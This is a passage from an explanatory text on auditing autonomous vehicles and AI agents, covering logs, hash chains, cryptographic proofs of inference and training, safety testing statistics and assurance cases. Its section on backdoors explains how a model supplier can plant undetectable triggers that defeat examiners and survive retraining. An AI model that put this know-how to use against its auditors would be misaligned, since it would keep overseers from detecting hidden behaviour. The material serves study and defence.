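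A log is sufficient for a question if the answer is the same for every history that could have produced that log. Whether a log is sufficient therefore depends on the question. An investigator can tell from the score whether the detector registered the pedestrian, but needs the image and the network to find out why the score was 0.43.

Control engineers ask something similar about sensors. A system is *observable* if its measured outputs over some period, together with its commands and equations of motion, determine its full state. Take a vehicle with distance d and constant speed v, measured every 0.1 seconds. If the log contains only distances, the first two entries are

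y₀ = d and y₁ = d − 0.1v.

If the log contains distances, these equations have one solution. Entries of 10 m and 9.2 m, taken 0.1 s apart, give a speed of 8 m/s, so the vehicle need not record its speed. If the log contains only speeds, both entries equal v. The distance appears in neither equation, so more speed entries would not reveal it.

It is hard for an auditor to work out a controller's internal state from its commands. The state may contain millions of numbers, and thresholds destroy information about them. For example, every score from 0 to 0.49 leads to the same brake command. But the auditor usually needs only the part of the state that bears on the question. Charisi and colleagues single out one part as crucial data for the black box, the internal state of the robot's "ethical governor", which checks its actions against ethical rules. They don't specify how often the box should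 record or how much time the recording should cover.

### Exact replay

With the replay described in section 1, the vehicle does not need to store every internal value. Besides the camera frames and the weights, the replay requires the rest of the software, any random numbers used, and a snapshot of the controller's memory to start from. The investigator can then inspect any unit of the network, including ones nobody thought to record.

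Replay works only if the second run repeats the first, and on parallel hardware it often doesn't, because of the rounding differences described in section 3. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the results of ordinary floating-point calculations vary with the program the processor runs and the number of inputs it handles together. In a language model's output, one changed word can change every word after it. The detector is less fragile because each replayed frame comes from the recording, but a score of 0.4999 on the road could become 0.5001 in the laboratory, and the replayed vehicle would brake when the real one had not. Timing can cause larger differences. If the camera and the planner run as separate processes, the planner may read a new frame in one run and the previous frame in the other.

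Developers can fix the order of all calculations, use whole numbers, or record the important outputs as well as the inputs. Recording the outputs adds little overhead and lets an investigator compare them with the results of a replay. If the log shows 0.43 and the replay gives 0.4301, the close match supports both. If the replay gives 0.62, the investigator knows that the software version, the hardware or the log differs from what was assumed.

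### Storage and privacy

The draft standard for the black box gives an example camera image of 307,200 bytes. A vehicle that makes 20 decisions a second and stores such an image for each one records about 22 gigabytes an hour. Storing only the numbers, at 100 bytes per decision, takes about 7 megabytes an hour.

An operator can save storage by keeping images only around unusual events, such as hard braking or a collision. Thirty seconds of images take only 184 megabytes. But if the detector misses a pedestrian and she jumps clear, the vehicle registers no unusual event and discards the images that would reveal the mistake. To cover such cases, the operator has to keep all images long enough to receive complaints, or save a random sample.

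Either policy means storing pictures of people without their consent. Blurring their faces before storage protects them, but the investigator can't replay the decision exactly, because the detector processed the unblurred image. The operator could encrypt the originals and give the key to someone else, who would release it only for an investigation. *Auditable Agents* mentions encryption, redaction and selective recording as ways to reduce the conflict, but does not establish which of them leave enough evidence for an audit.

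### A hash chain with three entries

After an accident, the company that holds the log may have a reason to change it. A *hash function* turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint is computed from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so the last fingerprint depends on the entire log.

A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new score in hundredths, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The chain starts from 0.

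| Entry | Recorded score | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes the first score to 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 43 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 39 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 16 | 53 |

If an insurer received the final fingerprint, 16, on the day of the accident, it can detect the alteration because the altered log ends in 53 instead. The toy function is too weak for real use, because a forger who also changes the second score to 0.79 restores the original fingerprints, 39 and then 16. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 makes it practically impossible to find such a substitute.

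The black box draft does not chain its records. Each record carries its own non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. (The draft also calls for a 64-bit checksum but leaves room for only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits.) Because the box overwrites its oldest records, a chained version would have to keep the fingerprint of the last record it deleted, or nobody could check the remaining ones.

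Even a strong chain protects only against changes made after someone outside the company has received a fingerprint. Until then, the company can rewrite the log and recalculate every fingerprint. A digital signature does not help if the company holds the signing key. The chain also does not show that an entry was true when the vehicle wrote it. If the software records 0.91 when the detector produced 0.43, whether through a fault or by design, the chain preserves the false score. The chain cannot reveal an event that the vehicle never recorded, either. Writing consecutively numbered entries at fixed intervals makes gaps visible, but software that decides what to record can still omit an event by writing an entry that says there is nothing to report.

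### Commitments

A log may record that "detector version 12" produced the score, but the investigator also needs to know that the weights the company hands over are the ones that were in the vehicle. To help with this, the company can give the regulator a *commitment* before the vehicle goes into service, which is a fingerprint of the weights combined with a secret random number. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, and the company cannot later produce different weights that match it. The random number matters when there are few possible values. Without it, someone could find a secret braking threshold by calculating the fingerprints of 0.01, 0.02 and so on until one matched.

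In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using commitments for automated decisions by public bodies and companies. The decision-maker commits to its rule in advance and afterwards proves that it applied that rule in each case. They call this procedural regularity. It prevents an agency from inventing a rule to fit a decision already made, but a bad rule applied to everyone also satisfies it. In a lottery, the agency must also be unable to choose the random numbers, or it could try different ones until its favourite won.

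### Proofs that a model produced an output

The investigator needs the weights to check a commitment directly, but the company may want to keep them secret. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that the committed weights produce a score of 0.43 for a given image, without revealing the weights.

Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose someone claims that

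| A | B | Claimed A × B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 0 1 | 2 1 |
| 3 4 | 1 0 | 4 5 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7. Multiplying them by B gives 7 and 5, and multiplying those by A gives 17 and 41. Multiplying 5 and 7 by the claimed product gives 17 and 55. Since 55 does not match 41, the claim is false (the 5 in the bottom row should be 3). For large matrices, this test is far quicker than multiplying them. A proof system applies related random tests to every step of the network. The prover must first commit to all intermediate values, because someone who knew the random numbers in advance could prepare a false result that passed.

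These systems do arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, so a false sum can look correct. Sable, the system Solberg describes, keeps remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, so it also proves that no step produces a number outside the range in which remainders are reliable.

Most published times are for language models, which are larger than the vehicle's detector. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve on GPT-2, an old model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM. Solberg reports times for Sable and for Anthropic's FlashProve. The systems ran on different hardware, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

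| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Measured or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s on 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | One inference | 388 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one graphics processor | Solberg |
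| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token | Windows of 1,024 tokens, 24 at a time | About 9 s per window on one graphics processor | Solberg |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a result as to compute it, and the proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). The proof takes up about 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. The proof is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs take up about 19 megabytes, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without such a limit, in which the work depends on the weights the model actually used.

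The proofs cover only what their designers specified. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply, and a server could cut a reply short and present it as complete. Sable covers every token, the point at which the reply stops, and the random choices between words, which the server cannot influence. However, Sable requires the provider to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and a proof about this version is no evidence about a server that runs the ordinary one. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agree on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions.

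Checking only a sample of the calculation takes much less computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals some of them for checking, which takes 12.4 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. The protocol reveals some weights and checks only part of the calculation, so it suits cases where a good chance of catching fraud is enough.

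If Sable's ratio held for the delivery vehicle's detector, proving every decision in an hour of driving would take 41 to 50 hours. Proving the three seconds before the crossing would take about two and a half minutes at most, which is easily practical after an accident. But the proof starts from the stored image. If someone swapped in a picture of an empty crossing before the vehicle recorded the image, the proof would correctly show what the detector does with that picture. A camera that signs each frame makes such a swap harder, but a sticker on the lens could still change the image before the camera signs it.

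A company could also prove that a secret network has passed a formal check of the kind described in section 3. *Certified but Private* (2026) does this in 45 seconds for a network with three layers of 20 units that recognises handwritten digits. Proofs that values appear in agreed tables take nearly 44 of those seconds. The computation required grows polynomially with the network's size, but a detector is many thousands of times larger than this network.

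### Proofs of training

A *proof of training* shows that a developer obtained a model's weights by applying a stated procedure to a committed set of data, which a proof of inference does not show. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it takes a long time, often involves random choices, and builds each step on the state left by the previous one.

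Early results cover small networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that took under a second to prove each training step for a network with 10 million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only *fine-tuning*, which adapts an already trained model, and by training only a small set of added parameters. In the faster of its two settings, proving a step on 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 seconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another takes about 47 hours, but a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

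*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving its checks on a 512-token challenge takes 15.7 seconds for its smallest model, with 125 million parameters, and 130.6 seconds for its largest, with 13 billion. These times are for testing the committed model on a short text, not for proving a whole training run.

A proof of training would establish that the developer used the committed images, but not that the images were suitable. The proof would be valid even if none of them showed a pushchair. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can later request the result of a chosen calculation, such as the number of training images labelled "pushchair", but would still have to trust the labels.

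### The five dimensions of *Auditable Agents*

Software agents that send emails, make payments or call other programs raise the same problems. *Auditable Agents* (April 2026) derives five conditions that a record must meet from the five parts of the audit verdict listed in section 1. These conditions also apply to the delivery vehicle.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the vehicle's log could fail |
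|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the planner sent a brake command, but not how strong |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits that a remote operator had just overridden a stop |
| Policy checkability | Can the record decide whether the action followed the rules? | It lacks the score, so nobody can tell whether "brake at 0.5 or above" was broken |
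| Responsibility attribution | Which component or person was behind it? | It names the planner but not the supplier's update that changed its input |
| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | The operator can edit it without leaving a trace |

Each dimension has measures, such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of required details recorded for each action. *Auditable Agents* also proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the verdict is "undecidable", however many events the system logs. The missing pedestrian score is an example of this problem. The result applies to rules a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", but not to rules such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

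The measurements come from three studies. In the first, a program scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Almost two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. These security findings suggest poor auditability but do not measure it.

The second study placed a checkpoint called Aegis between an agent and its tools. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, and wrote signed, hash-chained records. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, in which the delivery vehicle would travel less than 7 cm, so delay is a weak reason for not keeping good records. However, Aegis records which program made a call more reliably than who originally asked for it.

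The third study examined how to trace text to the agent that wrote it when logs are lost. Each agent's text carried a hidden statistical pattern, which let an auditor with the key assign 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. In a test that removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. Attribution at that level can provide a lead but is far too unreliable to assign blame.

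The researchers built all three tools themselves and have not yet fully audited any system. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows largely from their definition of accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. In the wider sense used in section 1, an operator can be legally accountable even without a log.

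### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act also requires providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases. It lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other systems, it leaves the choice of fields to their makers and to technical standards.

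Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty was to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a developer needs to check which dates are in force.

For road vehicles that need type approval, the Act leaves most requirements to vehicle law. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a tamper-protected data storage system for automated driving. This storage system records the time of certain events, including when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision.

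The regulation applies to cars on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, so it was not written for a delivery vehicle at a crossing. If the vehicle carried only this recorder, the investigator would learn little about the near miss except that the automated system was switched on. A system that fails to detect a pedestrian starts no emergency manoeuvre, and since she jumped clear, there was no collision to record.

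## What can an outside examiner establish?

Even if the recorder holds almost nothing about the near miss, a regulator can still test the vehicle. Suppose the regulator's engineers have one vehicle and a test track for two weeks, and must then decide whether the company may put a hundred such vehicles on the road. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as an independent body's legal, rather than scientific, assessment of whether a system complies with regulations. That assessment still needs evidence, and two weeks of testing can provide only a limited amount.

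### No failures in n trials

Suppose the vehicle approaches an occupied crossing n times and stops every time. If it fails with probability p on each approach, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, examiners reject every value of p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

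Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With one approach every five minutes for eight hours a day, the engineers complete 1,344 approaches in two weeks. If the vehicle stops every time, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about once in 450 approaches. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that it is below one in a million would take three million approaches without a failure, or 86 years at the same pace.

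The approaches must also be independent and resemble those the vehicle will make in service. If the engineers use the same dummy, coat and lighting every time, 1,344 approaches provide little more evidence than one.

### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this reasoning to road deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles (Fortune, 2016).

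A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count of k is roughly 1.96/√k. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance required without a death ranges from 272 to 214 million miles.

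The calculation ignores everything an examiner knows about a vehicle except its mileage. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objects that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence before testing. Suppose a design is either safe, with one death per billion miles, or dangerous, with one per 10 million. After 10 million miles without a death, an examiner who began at even odds should be 73 per cent confident that the design is safe, and one who began at 90 per cent should be 96 per cent confident. The second examiner had most of that confidence before the test, so someone has to justify it by other means.

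### Accelerated tests and simulation

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods besides road tests. GlobalSpec lists accelerated testing, simulators and scenario tests among the possibilities.

Accelerated testing concentrates on difficult situations. Suppose that at one crossing in 10,000 a person steps out so late that the vehicle barely has room to stop, and that the vehicle fails only in these cases. If it fails in a fraction q of them, its overall failure rate is q/10,000. To show that this rate is below one in a million, engineers need to show only that q is below 1 in 100, which takes 300 staged late cases instead of three million ordinary approaches.

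The saving depends on the figure of one in 10,000. If people step out late at one crossing in 1,000, the same 300 tests support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 100,000. The saving also depends on every failure belonging to a situation the engineers thought to stage. If the detector also misses pushchairs in easy conditions, they have left out cases they needed to test.

A simulator can run millions of approaches, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulated vehicle, as with ScenicProver. The engineers can repeat a random sample of the simulated runs on the track, but the rule of three also applies to this comparison. If track and simulator agree in all 300 cases, they could still disagree in 1 case out of 100.

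### What driverless fleets had shown by 2026

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That distance does not settle the question about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, while Waymo has driven mainly in cities.

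Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and for these and other more frequent outcomes the mileage is large enough.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 for average human drivers in the same areas. The 95 per cent interval for a count of three extends to about nine, still 85 per cent below the human figure, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

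An examiner should still check how Waymo calculated the benchmark. The company raises the human rate for injury crashes because drivers do not report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo publishes the data and identifies each crash report it uses, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

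The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

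These results describe past software on particular roads. Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), points out that Waymo's software and vehicles have kept changing since many of the miles were driven. Examiners must either restart n at zero with each update or, if they want to count earlier miles, have evidence that no update made the vehicle worse.

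On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a closed construction zone six days earlier, and another had tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not add to its injury figures. Its human benchmark also excludes freeways. Similar incidents in May had led to corrective measures, but Waymo's cars later entered construction zones again. A few incidents were enough to refute the claim that the cars reliably recognise a closed road, so the regulator did not need data from millions of miles of driving to reach its decision.

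### Three kinds of access

Besides driving the vehicle, examiners may be able to inspect its software and the company's files.

| Access | What examiners can do | What they could still miss at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Choose inputs and observe the scores or the braking | A failure on a kind of image they did not try |
| Internals (weights and code) | Search for failures systematically, attempt formal proofs and replay decisions | A gap in the training data or a badly chosen requirement |
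| Development records | Read requirements, training data, test results and incident reports | Tests or incidents that the company left out |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that examiners need at least access to a system's outputs, because this provides concrete evidence about the system. Output tests are easy to repeat and carry fewer risks than handing over the system's internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits require more. The two positions are compatible because the first paper presents output access as a minimum, which may not be enough for a rigorous audit.

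Access to a network's weights makes the search for counterexamples described in section 3 much faster. Suppose examiners want to know which small change to a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels lowers the detector's pedestrian score fastest. If they can see only outputs, they can change each of the 3,072 brightness values in turn and run the detector each time. With the weights, they can calculate all 3,072 effects in a single backward pass through the network.

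Development records can reveal problems that neither method finds. For example, a list of training images may show that none contains a pushchair, so examiners know to test the system with one. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes audits of the reasons for a system's decisions, its source code and its effects on people, and recommends combining them. It cites the finding that most serious accidents with automated systems result from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

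### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Even with complete access to a network, an examiner may not be able to find a *backdoor* left by a dishonest maker. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the network's output by slightly altering the input. For example, the supplier of the vehicle's detector might be able to make it miss any pedestrian by adding a faint pattern to the camera image.

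Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors can be undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm ("fast" in the sense of section 3) can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one. They constructed such backdoors for two levels of access.

A supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier from examiners who see only its outputs. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a small program that treats part of the image as a message and the faintest details of certain pixels as its signature. If the signature is valid, the program overrides the classifier. If a message has only one valid 256-bit signature, a random guess has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of being correct. The proof assumes only that one-way functions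 exist, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Examiners who read the code may notice the added program, but they still cannot find an image that triggers it.

The construction against examiners with full access works for fewer kinds of network, all with a single hidden layer. In one of them, training adjusts only the output layer and leaves the hidden layer's weights at their random starting values. A dishonest supplier draws these random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding this direction to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, and with it the network's decision. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that some modern encryption relies on. A similar construction for a ReLU network depends on the hardness of a different problem.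 Cryptographers believe these problems are hard but have not proved it.

| What examiners have | Signature backdoor | Random-weights backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Weights, code and training data | The added program may be visible | Undetectable |
| Proof that training followed the stated procedure | Ruled out | Still possible |
| The same proof, with random numbers the supplier could not choose | Ruled out | Ruled out |

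The proofs of training described in the previous section therefore need to cover the random numbers. The examiners can provide these numbers, or several parties can generate them jointly so that no single party controls the result. This works if the supplier only carries out a training procedure that someone else specified, but it is much harder if the customer also relies on the supplier to design it.

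An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably change how often the detector fails on normal images, so ordinary tests remain valid and 3/n is still a correct limit for those images. The limit does not apply to images altered by someone who holds the key. The 2022 proof also does not cover the large networks with many trained layers that vehicles use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to a class of deep networks, but these must begin with a fixed layer of random weights, and the key lets its holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

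### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who retrains the detector a little may not destroy a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a supplier can build any network so that standard retraining changes nothing. They also studied averaging the detector's output over many noisy copies of the image. This defeats the backdoor if the noise is much larger than the hidden pattern, but a supplier who knows how much noise the owner will add can use a larger pattern.

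Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a stronger defence for some problems. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose the correct output is known to follow a straight line, and a backdoor has corrupted the model's output at x = 3. To find the correct value there, the owner queries the model at two random points, say x = 5 and x = 9, and obtains 11 and 19. The line through these values gives 7 at x = 3, whatever the model outputs there. Repeating this with other random points and taking the median protects against the occasional corrupted answer.

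An examiner can use the method without trusting the model, but must know that the true answers lie close to a simple function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows such a function for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, so the defence does not yet help with the vehicle's detector.

Defenders have better prospects if the attacker can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the network must then learn the trigger rule from examples. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the network had can run the same training and learn the rule too. The proof does not cover how the defender would get these examples, and it does not apply to a supplier who controls the random numbers or the weights.

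*TARE* (2026) reports that one practical method for removing backdoors, which retrains a network to imitate a supposedly cleaned copy of itself, failed in all 14 cases because the copy still contained the backdoor. With a properly cleaned copy, the method succeeded in 13 of the 14. An examiner therefore learns little from hearing that a supplier applied a named defence, unless the supplier also shows that it worked on that network.

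### Joining the evidence

Since no single test is sufficient, developers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case. It contains a *claim* about the system, an *argument* that the claim follows from narrower claims, *evidence* for each narrower claim, and the *assumptions* they depend on. Waymo, for instance, uses a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, to decide whether a software release is safe enough, and later checks that decision against crash statistics.

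Farrell and colleagues describe how engineers assessed the safety of a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. The engineers first derived safety requirements from hazards such as hitting a person or causing an explosion. They then examined whether one fault could disable several protections, and tested in a laboratory and a simulator whether the drone could retrace its path and land after a failure.

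The main claim about the delivery vehicle might be that it stops before any crossing on its approved route if a person is on the crossing when the vehicle is 12 m away. The argument is that this claim is true if all of the following claims are true.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector reports the person by 12 m, the vehicle stops in time | Proof from the stopping formula | Speed at most 8 m/s, delay at most 0.5 s, braking at least 4 m/s² |
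| The delay and the brakes stay within those limits | 3,000 brake tests, none outside the limits | The tests cover the tyres, brake pads and road surfaces in service |
| The detector reports the person by 12 m | 3,000 staged approaches, no misses | The people, clothing and weather in the tests resemble those on the route |
| The vehicle runs the software that the engineers tested | A cryptographic commitment to the tested version | Every update leads to a new review |

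By the rule of three, the brake tests and the staged approaches are each consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 1,000. The combined rate is therefore at most one in 500, with at least 90 per cent confidence. A vehicle that meets 20 occupied crossings a day could fail once every 25 days without contradicting the evidence. Nobody would accept that rate, but without the table a reader might have been satisfied with a valid proof and 6,000 successful tests.

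The weakest assumption is that the staged approaches resemble the route. If none of them included a pushchair, another 3,000 of the same kind would not help. The developer could add approaches with pushchairs, or add a radar that also triggers the brakes. If the radar missed one person in 100, independently of the camera, the limit on detection failures would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. But a parked van can hide a child from both sensors, so independence also needs evidence.

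The main claim also does not cover a person who steps out when the vehicle is 5 m away. An examiner can find this gap only by questioning the claim itself, since all the evidence for it may be sound.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

In 2021 researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, each of which produces a piece of the argument together with its evidence:

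1. Define the component's role in the system and the hazards to which it could contribute.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, such as "report every person on the crossing by 12 m".
3. State what the data must contain, and show that the collected data meet this description.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in doing so.
5. Verify the model with data kept from its developers, and with formal proofs where possible.
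6. Install the model in the system, test it there, and monitor whether its assumptions hold in use.

The missing pushchair should come to light in stage 3, provided that somebody includes pushchairs in the description of the data.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It covers the whole autonomous product, including maintenance and behaviour when no human driver is available to take over. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for risk. Developers must consider its long lists of hazards and common mistakes. The standard also requires an independent assessment and indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true in service. For the delivery vehicle, one indicator could be how often the detector first reports a person at less than 12 m.

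### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 supports her warning. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed its safety case the year before. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, had harmed the preparation of the case.

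Defenders reply that engineers can be just as biased when they fill in a checklist, and that a written argument at least lets an outsider attack a particular step. In their Assurance 2.0 approach, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask developers to search for *defeaters* (reasons a claim might be false) and to record how they dealt with each one. "No staged approach included a pushchair" would be a defeater for the claim about the detector.

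Searching for defeaters, the reasons a safety argument might be wrong, works well if the people who search gain nothing from approval. Developers who believe the vehicle is safe may list only the doubts they can already settle. A regulator could pay a separate team to write the strongest case against the vehicle, which would also show whether the developers had overlooked anything important.

### The Cruise collision

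All these methods depend on what the examiner receives. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had therefore moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still.

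The vehicle's cameras had recorded the event, and Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, the employees planned to show the full video without describing the dragging. Internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and the employees did not tell the officials what they had missed. The department said it saw only the part up to the first stop. It obtained the full video about ten days later and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

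Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that the employees had set out to deceive the department. Cruise's early written reports to the federal road safety agency had also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay that agency a $1.5 million penalty, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

Fairly simple technical measures could have revealed the dragging sooner. A few seconds of speed readings are enough to show whether a car moved again after it stopped. If the taxi had automatically sent its log to the department, officials would not have depended on a video call or on what Cruise chose to mention. With a list of the files and their lengths, they would have known how much of the recording they had yet to see. On a standard form, Cruise would have had to give a definite answer about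 whether the vehicle moved after the impact.

None of these measures would have protected the pedestrian. Cruise would have needed to foresee that a person might be under the car after a collision, and to test whether the software kept the car still. Stronger cryptography would not have helped the regulator, because the part of the video that the officials saw was genuine and a check for tampering would have found nothing wrong.

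## How can responsibility for a harm be traced?

Once California's regulators had the whole Cruise video, they knew what the taxi had done, but they still had to decide who was responsible. Responsibility covers at least three questions: what caused the harm, who could have prevented it, and who must answer for it. The answers can differ. A wet road can cause a collision, but it can't be held liable. A passer-by might have prevented the collision by shouting, but usually has no duty to do so. An owner may have to pay for damage she could not have prevented. Researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of causing and preventing a harm. Who must answer for it depends on laws, contracts and professional duties.

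### Structural causal models

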